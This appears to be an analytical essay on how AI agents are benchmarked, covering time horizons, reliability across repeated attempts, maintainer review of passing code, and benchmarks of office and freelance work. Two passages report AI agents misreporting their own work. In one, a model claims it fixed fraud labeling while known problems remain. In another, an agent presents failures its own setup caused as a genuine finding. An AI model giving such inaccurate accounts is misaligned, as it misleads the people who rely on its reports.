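METR fits its curve by assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption with results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. They used item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing that jointly estimates the difficulty of test items and the ability of test takers, and let the data determine how difficulty rises with human time.

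Difficulty barely rose with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose in close to a straight line elsewhere. Raising an AI system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their statistical models also predicted results on unseen families of tasks better than METR's type of curve did. Most of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

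For the strongest systems, the different curves nearly coincide. When Nguyen and Fithian calculated each system's underlying ability without converting it to minutes, the rescaled values almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good guide to how fast AI is improving at these tasks, even where it gives the wrong number of minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

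Longer tasks could break this pattern. Nguyen and Fithian had no tasks longer than about 30 hours, and they see no reason in principle why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate beyond that. A small improvement could double a model's horizon if 40-hour and 80-hour tasks are about equally hard for AI, while real progress could barely raise it if difficulty rises steeply at that length.

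## Isolated skill and integrated capability

Benchmark items differ from real work in more than length. An employee who fixes a bug in a day has also chosen that bug over others, taken colleagues' code into account and tried to avoid causing later problems. The employee then has to do as well again the next day. An *isolated task* lacks the context, earlier work, other skills or repeated demands that surround it in real work. *Integrated capability* is the ability to combine skills over a whole piece of work, reliably and in context.

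### Four kinds of isolation

A test isolates *by skill* when it measures one ability at a time. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. On each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The models had all the knowledge and instructions they needed, so any failure was in carrying out the instructions.

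A test isolates a skill *by context* when it supplies everything the system needs to know. The tool-use tests that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) reviewed in *τ-bench* gave all the relevant information in one opening instruction. In their own test, a customer service agent has to get the facts from a simulated customer and follow a policy document. For example, it may have to refuse to change a basic economy ticket and offer to cancel and rebook it instead. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) noted that agents seemed to struggle when they had to seek out information.

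Isolation *by time* means that the test is one short episode without later consequences. An item in SWE-bench Verified ends once the repaired code passes its tests, and nobody has to maintain the repair.

Isolation *by attempt* means that one success is enough, however many attempts failed. For example, Epoch AI retires a problem from FrontierMath: Open Problems as soon as someone solves it.

Testing a skill in isolation does no harm when the real task is isolated in the same way. Mathematicians who wanted a Hadamard matrix of order 668 needed only the matrix. They could check it in moments, it didn't have to fit in with earlier work, and failed attempts would not have made a successful one less useful.

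A test can avoid one kind of isolation and keep another. MirrorCode's tasks can take days, but they still isolate by context. For *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built simulated businesses where an agent must question users, follow policies and update records. They restore the records before every attempt so that attempts don't affect one another. This makes the attempts comparable, but an agent never has to deal with the results of mistakes it made in earlier attempts.

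### What isolated items leave untested

Finishing a whole piece of work takes several skills, the judgment to choose between them, and the ability to recover from errors and get consistent results. Questions that each test one skill leave out some of these demands, so a high score on them doesn't establish that a model can finish the whole piece of work.

The effect of task length on AI performance depends on the kind of work. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks in three fields. Average success fell from 76% on tasks that take people up to five minutes to 52% on those that take two hours or more. The average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions from an agent, compared with 15 to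 25 for software tasks of the same length. The study capped each attempt at 120,000 input tokens, so some of the longest tasks may have failed because the agent ran out of tokens.

The claim about isolated items applies to a test only to the extent that the test isolates a skill. A FrontierMath problem comes with no hint about which method to use, and a model may have to recognise a dead end and start again. The problem therefore tests whether a model can choose a method and recover from a failed attempt, though only within mathematics.

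With those qualifications, the conclusion holds. Of the ten models Khanal tested, GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks, 94.9%, but only 66.7% on the longest. DeepSeek V3 scored 92.9% on the shortest tasks, too close to GLM-4.5 Air to separate them, and 79.8% on the longest. The two models that did worst on the shortest tasks also did worst on the longest, so the short tasks were more useful for ruling out weak models than for distinguishing between good ones.

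### Steps, errors and repairs

Suppose a task has $t$ steps, a system gets each step right with probability $p$, and any error ruins the result. The chance of completing the task is $p^t$. With 99% accuracy and 100 steps, that gives

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37 .$$

A system that looks almost perfect on single steps would fail this task nearly two times in three. Sinha and colleagues rearrange the rule to give the number of steps, $H$, that a system can complete at a success rate $s$:

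$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p} .$$

If every step of a task must be correct and errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. A gain of less than one percentage point per step therefore lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate.

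Agents also repair some of their errors. If they repair a share $r$, the chance of completing the task becomes

$$\bigl(1-(1-p)(1-r)\bigr)^t .$$

For 100 steps at 99% accuracy, the result depends heavily on $r$:

| Share of errors repaired | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 37% |
| 17% | 43% |
| 70% | 74% |
| 90% | 90% |

The two middle rows use repair rates from a real test. *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) recorded 590 errors in 96 attempts to build web pages from design files, and the agents repaired 70% of them. They repaired more than 85% of the errors that came with precise feedback, like a compiler's, but only one of the six configuration errors, for which the feedback was ambiguous.

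These rates probably overstate how well agents recover in general, because 71% of the recorded errors were failed tool calls, which are easy to notice. In the simulated businesses that Li and colleagues built, many failed attempts made valid changes to the records and ended without an error message, so the agent had less reason to look for a mistake.

The product rule also assumes that accuracy stays the same from step to step, which it didn't in the running-total task. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in earlier turns, models made more errors in later ones, and larger models were no less affected. Versions of Qwen3 that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. GPT-5, which also reasoned first, could add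 up more than 2,100 numbers in a single turn at least 80% of the time. By the product rule, that is about one error in 10,000 steps.

Reasoning doesn't remove every effect of length. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) ran four experiments on two open reasoning models. Asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first half, even though those steps were the same in both versions of the task. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop.

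The philosopher Toby Ord applied a version of the product rule to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human, its 80% time horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. METR had found that the 80% horizon was a quarter to a sixth as long. Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and concluded that failure becomes less likely as a task goes on.

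Zhao shows that the time-horizon curve alone can't establish this, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are hard, with a 50% chance of failure in each hour, and half are easy, with a 10% chance. The agent fails on 30% of the tasks in the first hour, but on only 24% of those that remain in the second. The failure rate falls even though no task gets easier, because a smaller share of the remaining tasks are hard.

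### One success or every success

For repeated attempts at a whole task, *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If every attempt has a 70% chance of success, then

$$\text{pass@8} = 1-0.3^8 \approx 99.99\%, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum 8} = 0.7^8 \approx 6\% .$$

The first measure suits a programmer who can run eight attempts and keep one that passes the tests. Yao and colleagues proposed the second for work such as customer service, where every customer with the same request should get the right result.

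To estimate both from $n$ attempts at a task, of which $c$ succeeded, evaluators calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

and average the results over all tasks. If four out of five attempts succeed, for example, there are ten ways to pick two of the five. Six of those pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 60%. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%.

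A model with a high pass@k but a much lower single-attempt score can find solutions it doesn't produce consistently. Training may make those successes more frequent, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what the model could do after more training.

The 6% figure for pass^8 assumes that every task has the same 70% success rate, but real tasks vary in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. If it solves the last group half the time, its average success rate is 50%. With a 50% chance on every task, pass^8 would be 0.4% and pass@8 would be 99.6%. With METR's mix of tasks, pass^8 is about 33% and pass@8 about 67%. The agent is therefore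 much more consistent than a uniform success rate would imply, and retrying helps it much less.

Repeated runs of the same task often succeed or fail together. Nguyen and Fithian, whom Zhao cites, found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data ended in all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt and about 25% on all eight attempts. If each attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, it would have solved only about 2% on all eight.

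### What studies of reliability have found

Even so, models that complete a task once often fail to do so consistently. Li and colleagues gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as processing a refund or updating an insurance claim. A program compared the final records with the correct ones and failed any attempt with a wrong, missing or extra change.

| Model | Single attempt | At least one of 20 | All 20 |
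|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 solved 241 tasks in all 20 attempts and failed 106 tasks every time. Kimi-K3 solved many more tasks at least once but could repeat far fewer of its successes. A company that wants an agent to issue refunds unsupervised should prefer Opus 5, although Kimi-K3 would rank well ahead on a leaderboard that counted the best of 20 attempts. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts but second on solving tasks all 20 times.

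Software tasks can also involve a choice between a model that solves more tasks at least once and one that solves more tasks every time. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once in five attempts on 47 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 36. But Astra earned full credit on all five attempts for 15 tasks, compared with nine for Opus 5.5.

An average score can hide this kind of variation. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 of 555 tasks in each of two rounds, but 30 results changed between them. Over three rounds, it averaged 85.5% but passed only 78.2% of the tasks every time. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found a wider gap, with agents passing 24 tasks at least once in five runs but only 12 of them every time.

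Whether reliability is improving depends on what counts as reliable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. They concluded that large gains in accuracy over two years had brought only small gains in reliability.

This result comes partly from how the study measures the consistency of outcomes. It averages $(2p-1)^2$ over all tasks, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always or never solves it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. If a new model always solves tasks that its predecessor always failed, pass^5 rises but this consistency score stays the same. The study is therefore better evidence that agents are still unpredictable on many tasks than that they haven't become reliable on more tasks.

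Rabanser and colleagues argue that capability guarantees reliability only at 100% accuracy. If an agent always fails the same 10% of tasks, its users can learn to keep those tasks away from it, but they can't do this if it fails 10% of the time at random. Someone who reviews every result can still tolerate random failures, as programmers do with coding assistants, but an agent working unsupervised doesn't get that review.

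### A thousand problems and one project

METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as one long task. A model with 99% accuracy on each problem would solve about 990 of them, but would have only a 0.004% chance of solving them all. That chance matters only if one wrong answer spoils the rest. A publisher preparing an answer key, for example, could use the model's answers and have an editor find and fix the ten or so wrong ones. Requiring all thousand to be right would make the test far harder, but it still wouldn't show whether the model can use the result of one problem in the next.

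The harness affects the result too. Zhao found that models were less accurate on the same steps in a longer task, even when the steps were independent. A harness that sends each maths problem to the model separately would avoid that loss, but it couldn't do so for a project in which each step depends on the result of the one before.

A candidate might pass exams in structural analysis, materials, budgeting and contract law but be unable to run the construction of a bridge. A defender of such exams could reply that they only left out a skill, such as keeping the client informed, and that one more exam would cover it.

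A separate test can sometimes cover the skill that made an agent fail a larger task. *sudo L7* (2026) tests AI agents on the work of senior software engineers, and the best, Claude Fable 5.2, passes 52.2% of attempts. On one task, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more than Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, but it failed because it reported that it had "fixed the fraud labeling" while known problems remained. Accurate reporting could be tested separately.

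More exams can't solve the whole problem, though. A candidate who sees an exam headed "contract law" knows which skill to use, so a set of such exams never tests whether the candidate can choose the right skill. Performance can also drop when a task combines skills, even if exams have covered each one. Sinha and colleagues found that models were much more accurate at looking up numbers and at adding them as separate tasks than when one task required both.

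Testing skills in isolation can also make a system look less capable than it is. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI notes that some models still fail trick questions, for instance by suggesting that someone walk to a nearby car wash to get their car cleaned. He suspects that models would catch such mistakes more often during a larger task. If so, a low score on trick questions would be a poor measure of how well they do practical work. Checking this would require tests of complete work.

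### Finding out why a system fails

An agent that fails at a week-long project may have misread the request, reasoned badly or lost track of what it had already done, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Burnham defends reasoning benchmarks because they can show whether poor reasoning is a plausible explanation.

The running-total experiment shows what isolation can reveal. Sinha and colleagues supplied the plan and the knowledge, and showed that models can fail through execution alone. Other researchers had taken failures on long puzzles as evidence that models couldn't reason. Sinha and colleagues also planted errors in the earlier turns to separate the effect of past mistakes from the effect of length. That would be very hard to do in an ordinary project, where changing one early step changes most of what follows.

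This is a good reason to keep isolated tests, but a high score on one still isn't evidence of integrated capability. Sinha and colleagues regard progress on their task as necessary for long real-world work, but not sufficient. A low score identifies only a possible cause of an agent's failure to complete a project. To confirm it, a developer has to fix the weakness and see whether the agent then completes the project.

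Evaluators can also look for the causes of an agent's results within complete tasks. In LH-Bench, AI judges read the records of the web-page projects and scored four parts of the work separately. All three agents did worst at extracting the colours and other styles that a design reuses. The agent with the lowest overall score was better than the other two at checking that its pages worked.

Gupta and Chandwani then reran three of the projects without the expert instructions that agents normally received. Without them, the score of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for checking its pages fell from 2.67 out of 5 to 1.00. This is weak evidence because Codex made only two pairs of runs, but the method directly tests how one change affects the whole job. It also needs a full run for every comparison, whereas a program can generate and grade thousands of running totals.

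## Passing results checked against whole pieces of work

To find out what an automatic test leaves out, researchers can show work that passed it to the people who would have to use it. This is easiest in software, because open-source projects already have such people, called *maintainers*. They decide which proposed changes go into a project's code and have to work with that code afterwards.

### How a bug report becomes a test item

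SWE-bench takes its items from the public history of open-source projects. When a contributor fixes a reported bug, the project usually keeps the report, the old code, the fix, and some new tests that show the bug is gone. The model gets the report and the old code, and edits the code without seeing the new tests. The grader then runs the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, along with others that passed both before and after. The model solves the item only if all of them pass.

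According to Digital Applied (2026), the original SWE-bench has 2,294 items. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 items that people checked, taken from Python projects such as Django and scikit-learn. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led one leaderboard for this subset with a score of 95%.

The method takes little extra work because contributors have already written the tests as part of their ordinary work. But they wrote each test to check a particular fix, not anyone else's, so the tests can accept a bad change or reject a good one.

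### What maintainers thought of passing changes

In March 2026 METR published a study of bad code changes that pass automatic tests. Four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes, of which 265 had passed the tests. The changes covered 95 of the 500 items and came from five models released in 2024 and 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change. It asked them to accept each change or request revisions, as they would in their normal work.

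The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted in the past, and this time they accepted only 68% of them. METR treated that figure as the best result anyone could expect from these reviewers. If maintainers accept a share $m$ of a model's changes, its adjusted acceptance rate is

$$m' = \frac{m}{0.68} ,$$

so a model with 34% acceptance gets an adjusted score of 50%.

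The five models passed the automatic tests on about 56% of the items. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was about 32%, on average 24 percentage points lower. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would therefore not have been accepted into the project. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points, and the maintainers rejected more than 60% of the passing changes.

The adjustment rests on only 47 human fixes, so the true acceptance rate for such fixes could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. That would put the gap between about 18 and 30 points. METR's published margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty. Reviewers may also have recognised some of the old fixes, which would make the human figure too high and the models look worse than they are. Still, even an 18-point gap would be large.

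Some of the rejected changes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code, or didn't properly fix the bug even though every test passed. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 items, nine more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work. Many changes that would previously have failed the tests now passed but fell short on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then passed only three more items than Opus 4, but its code was better. The automatic scores alone would have shown a big improvement followed by a small one.

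Over the whole period, acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the automatic score. This difference is much weaker evidence than the gap itself. When METR counted only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to about 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas a human contributor normally gets feedback and tries again. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems. However, METR made the standard easier to meet in one respect by asking maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally expect from a contributor.

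The study therefore measures first drafts, and feedback would probably have raised the acceptance rate by an unknown amount. In a test by Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, agents working alone completed between 4% and 68% of a selection of simple jobs, according to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*. Comments from experts raised the completion rate, but took up much more of people's time and never made the agents reliable across all the jobs. If the same holds for software, some of the changes that maintainers rejected were close to usable, but someone would have had to spend more time reviewing them.

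### Tests that reject good work

METR found few cases where the tests rejected a valid fix. Its maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 items, and found a valid fix for only one item. Because the sample was small, the tests could still be rejecting valid fixes on up to about 19% of such items.

OpenAI has found many more mistakes of this kind in a related benchmark. After an audit of SWE-bench Verified turned up flawed items and contamination, the company recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public items rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and reports in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that an automatic filter flagged 286 items. AI agents investigated each flagged item and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken. In a separate review,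 five software engineers checked each flagged item and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Many of the broken items could fail a correct solution. Some tests required details of the code that the instructions never mentioned, and some instructions pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Other items had tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named thin tests as the main problem on 9.4% of all items, and the agents did so on 4.1%.

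The best model scored 80.3%, though the highest possible score would be about 70% if no model could pass a broken item. It passed 587 items, and even by the agents' lower count of broken items, only 531 were sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Thin tests explain at most about 30 of these. On the rest, the model met requirements that the instructions left out or got wrong. It may have guessed well from the surrounding code or seen the original fix in training, since many of the projects are public. Subtracting the broken items from the maximum therefore doesn't give the highest achievable score here, though it gives a reasonable estimate for FrontierMath's faulty problems.

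A grader that makes both kinds of mistake can distort scores in either direction. Suppose a share $q$ of a model's changes are really good, the tests reject a share $a$ of the good ones, and they accept a share $b$ of the bad ones. The score is then

$$s = (1-a)\,q + b\,(1-q) .$$

With both error rates at 20%, the results are:

| Changes that are really good | Score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% |
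| 90% | 74% |

The score overstates the weak model's ability and understates the strong one's. In the middle row the score is exactly right, but only because the mistakes cancel out, and the grader is still wrong about one item in five. As models improve and most of their changes go from bad to good, the main danger shifts from accepting bad work to rejecting good work.

### FrontierCode's stricter standard

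FrontierCode is designed to build maintainers' judgment into the grading. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, recruited more than 20 maintainers to write tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers also wrote the grading criteria, some of which are *blocking*. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and any other change gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each model's score is an average over five attempts.

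FrontierCode's instructions are deliberately less complete than those in most coding tests. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) contrasts them with a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on tasks they carry out by typing commands. That task is to write a faster version of a program for comparing networks. Its instructions list the cases the hidden tests will cover and require the new version to be at least 5,000 times as fast. FrontierCode's instructions may point out a bug in one part of the code when the same bug also exists in a parallel part. A good engineer would look for it there and fix both.

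Cognition released the second version in October 2026, with larger changes to make and 43% more blocking criteria:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The gap between the first and last of these models grew from about 10 points on the older version to 28 on FrontierCode 2.0. The two leaders' scores fell far less than the others', so the new version separates strong models from weaker ones much better.

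Opus 5.5's score of 45.5% means that it met every blocking criterion in at least 45.5% of its attempts, because an attempt that fails one scores zero and no attempt can score more than 100%. The share is probably higher, since attempts that met every blocking criterion could still lose points on lesser ones. The score doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the changes.

The standard may also be stricter than the one maintainers apply in practice. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, often because Cognition's reviewers found a subtle fault in the original. METR's maintainers were evidently also stricter than their projects had once been, since they rejected nearly a third of the human fixes they saw. Scoring the original human changes on the same criteria would show how far the 45.5% score is from that of ordinary professional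 work.

Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, which launched the first version of the benchmark, reports a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. False positives here are bad work that the grader accepts. A grader can always reduce them by being harsher, and one that rejected everything would have none, so the figure would mean more alongside the share of good changes that FrontierCode rejects.

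### Office documents and freelance projects

Work outside software seldom comes with tests that can be reused, so benchmark makers have to judge it in other ways. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares two prominent attempts, OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety built with the data company Scale AI.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
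|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | Mostly research and writing, from 44 occupations | Design, video, audio, 3D models and web pages |
| Origin of the tasks | Experts devised them | Freelancers had done them for paying clients |
| Number of tasks | 1,320 | 240 |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Question for the expert judges | Which result is better, the AI's or the person's? | Is the AI's result at least as good as the person's? |
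| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

In one GDPval task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a client from a spreadsheet of prices. One of the longest projects in the Remote Labor Index is to make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features from a few photographs. The freelancer who did it reported spending 60 hours on it.

GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74% on GDPval, counting ties. Experts preferred the model's work in 60% of comparisons, called 14% a tie, and preferred the human's work in the other 26%. If the model and the professionals had been equally good, with the same share of ties, the score would have been 57%. By this measure the model had already surpassed the professionals, and models have improved since.

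Brand and Burnham nevertheless expect that even models with very high GDPval scores would be far from able to automate these jobs. Each task is a single complete request with the necessary files attached. The model can't ask the client questions, and it doesn't have to find the relevant files on a crowded office computer or remember company policy. Other people have already decided what is needed and will check the result. Brand and Burnham expect an effect like that of coding agents, where people do less of the work by hand and spend more time planning, delegating and checking.

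It is also unclear how much appearance influenced the judges. A polished report can look better than a plain one in a side-by-side comparison but be less useful to the client.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have barely moved. According to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects at launch in late 2025, and the top result was still below 5% in mid-2026. That is a rise from six of the 240 projects to fewer than twelve.

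Results on APEX-Agents, a third benchmark that Brand and Burnham examined, give reason to doubt that AI can do a day's work but not a week's. Its tasks in banking, consulting and law take people only about two hours, yet in February the best model scored 30%, far below the top score on GDPval. This may be partly because the agent has to find what it needs among duplicate files and half-finished projects for other clients. But the benchmark's makers also revised the tasks to make them harder for models, and an AI grader checks the answers against a list of facts. The scores on the three benchmarks are not on a common scale.

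The type of output probably explains much of the difference between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Models are generally weaker with pictures, sound and 3D objects than with text, and nearly all the work in the Remote Labor Index is visual or audio. Like GDPval tasks, projects in the Remote Labor Index come as one complete request, though this is more realistic for freelancers, who often know little about the client's business. The 70-point gap is therefore poor evidence of how a model's performance changes when a task stops being self-contained.

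### Obstacles that the test creates

Some failures on the Remote Labor Index may be due mostly to the test setup rather than the models. One of its harnesses gives the agent a Linux desktop, where Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run, so the agent has to use less capable substitutes. Another strongly encourages agents to make videos with Veo 3 Preview, a model that often gets written text wrong. The first evaluations gave agents one hour in total, with little useful software installed, for projects that had taken people 29 hours on average.

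A later version of the test had a longer time limit and more software. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 4% on it, so the short time limit was not the main reason for the low scores, though the missing applications may still matter.

APEX-Agents may have a similar problem. Its agents get 79 special tools, many of which only repackage common Python tools that models can already use. Brand and Burnham suspect that the agents would get better results with an ordinary coding harness.

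Whether an obstacle should count against a model depends on the job. An employer would buy Photoshop for a designer, so a test without it understates what the model could do at work. But employees deal with confusing folders of old files every day, so a test that tidies them away makes the model look more capable than it is.

A test can also become too easy as its tasks go out of date. About 5% of GDPval tasks are set at a time that has now passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

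### Agents' Last Exam

The Remote Labor Index has three experts judge each of its 240 projects, so testing one system takes 720 judgments. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to test whole projects without human judges. Their benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, has 1,490 tasks from 55 fields of work, though 323 of the tasks were still awaiting a final check when the paper came out. More than 250 professionals helped build it, many by submitting projects that had taken them days or weeks. The agent gets a remote computer with the software that people in the field use, and has to click through menus as well as type commands.

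A program then compares the results with a reference, which limits the projects that can be included. Sun and colleagues would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters", because no program can check whether the game is good. They would accept a request to rebuild an existing game, since a program can compare the maps and characters with the original. The agent still has to do a lot of connected work, but somebody else has already decided what the game should be, so the task leaves out much of the judgment that METR's newer exercises were meant to test.

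Clauday's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) reports an overall pass rate of 26.2% for the best setup, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, which had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench. That setup fully passed fewer than half of the tasks in the easiest tier and fewer than 10% in the hardest. Averaged over all the main setups, the pass rate in the hardest tier was below 1%.

These figures date from the first half of 2026, and OpenAI has since released several stronger models. The figures also count only full passes, so an agent that did nine tenths of a week-long project correctly would get no credit. This scoring is fair if the client needs a finished product, but it makes the hardest tier a poor guide to how much of the work agents can take over.

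Researchers also disagree about which fields a benchmark should cover. GDPval and Agents' Last Exam aim to cover the economy broadly, using official data on industries and occupations. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls this a mistake, because the best models are too expensive for many ordinary tasks and will have most of their effect in a few fields. Its benchmark leaves out government and real estate and covers areas such as chip design, biology and cybersecurity. This selection suits a company deciding whether the newest model is worth its price, but estimating how much of all office work AI could do requires the broader sample.

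### Epoch AI's own work

An organisation can avoid the problem of choosing a representative sample by testing AI on its own work. Epoch AI began with Anson Ho, a senior researcher, who gave AI systems some of his own tasks in early 2026 and counted a task as complete only if he would want to use the result. In one task, described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, an agent had to move an article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter. It transferred part of the text to the newsletter but had serious trouble with the footnotes. Another task was to recreate an interactive web page for an economic model. The systems failed every task, though Ho expected that to change before the end of the decade.

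Epoch AI then turned this into a larger collection of tasks that its staff do regularly, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, and Epoch grades the results against the criteria it would apply to an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported results for six leading models in October. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came top, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average.

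Epoch would have rejected every one of those results or sent it back for revision. The criteria that AI met may also have been the easy ones, so 65% doesn't mean that AI is about two thirds of the way to doing the work. The models were better at well-defined tasks like coding than at open-ended ones. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

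When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do, although its own setup had caused them. An automatic test could have confirmed that the experiment ran and produced a report, but it took someone who understood the experiment's purpose to notice that the main finding was false.

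Fable 5.1 had trouble with graphic design. It had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while one of Epoch's designers made a simple, clear chart from the same request.

The newer models that Hong tested in November, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, did not meet Epoch's standard either.

These scores leave out some of the work that AI has already taken over. Epoch removed a task that involved making basic charts because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the average score could stay at 65% for years while AI does more and more of Epoch's work. The number of tasks removed would then be a better sign of progress than the score.

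### Open-world evaluations

Ho's experiment is close to what researchers call an *open-world evaluation*, in which an agent does one or a few long, real tasks in ordinary surroundings, such as live websites, instead of a sealed test environment. People judge the result and read the record of what the agent did.

People watching an agent can assess work that no program can grade. They can also notice problems that nobody thought to include in a test, such as the footnotes that Ho's agent couldn't manage, and deal with incidental obstacles. If an agent can't log in to a website, an evaluator can do it for the agent, note the help and let the work continue, whereas an automatic benchmark would count the same problem as a failure.

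The main weakness is the small number of tasks. An agent that fails all of five representative tasks could still have a true success rate of up to 45% on work of that kind. Judges also disagree. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human fixes that their projects had once accepted. If other judges were as strict, a competent professional would have only about a 15% chance of getting five out of five pieces of work accepted, so a model's failure to get all five accepted would be very weak evidence that it was worse than a professional.

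The results are also hard to repeat. Websites change, and a real job may only need doing once. Even GDPval, which has fixed tasks but lets models search the web, had dead links in two public tasks within months of its release. When a new model does better than an old one on a live task, the task may have become easier. An evaluator can avoid this by running both models at the same time, but old models aren't always available, and people have to judge twice as much work.

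Open-world evaluations are therefore best suited to finding out whether an agent can do something at all, because one clear success is enough to show that it can. They are much less useful for ranking similar models or measuring a trend, which require many comparable results.

Whole pieces of work can also supply ideas for cheaper tests. An evaluator who had seen GPT-6 Astra mistake its own error for a discovery could write a hundred small experiments, each with a planted fault such as a budget set too low, and count how often a model noticed. A program could do most of the grading. The evaluator would still have to go back to real research to check whether a model that passed would also notice faults in experiments it had designed itself.

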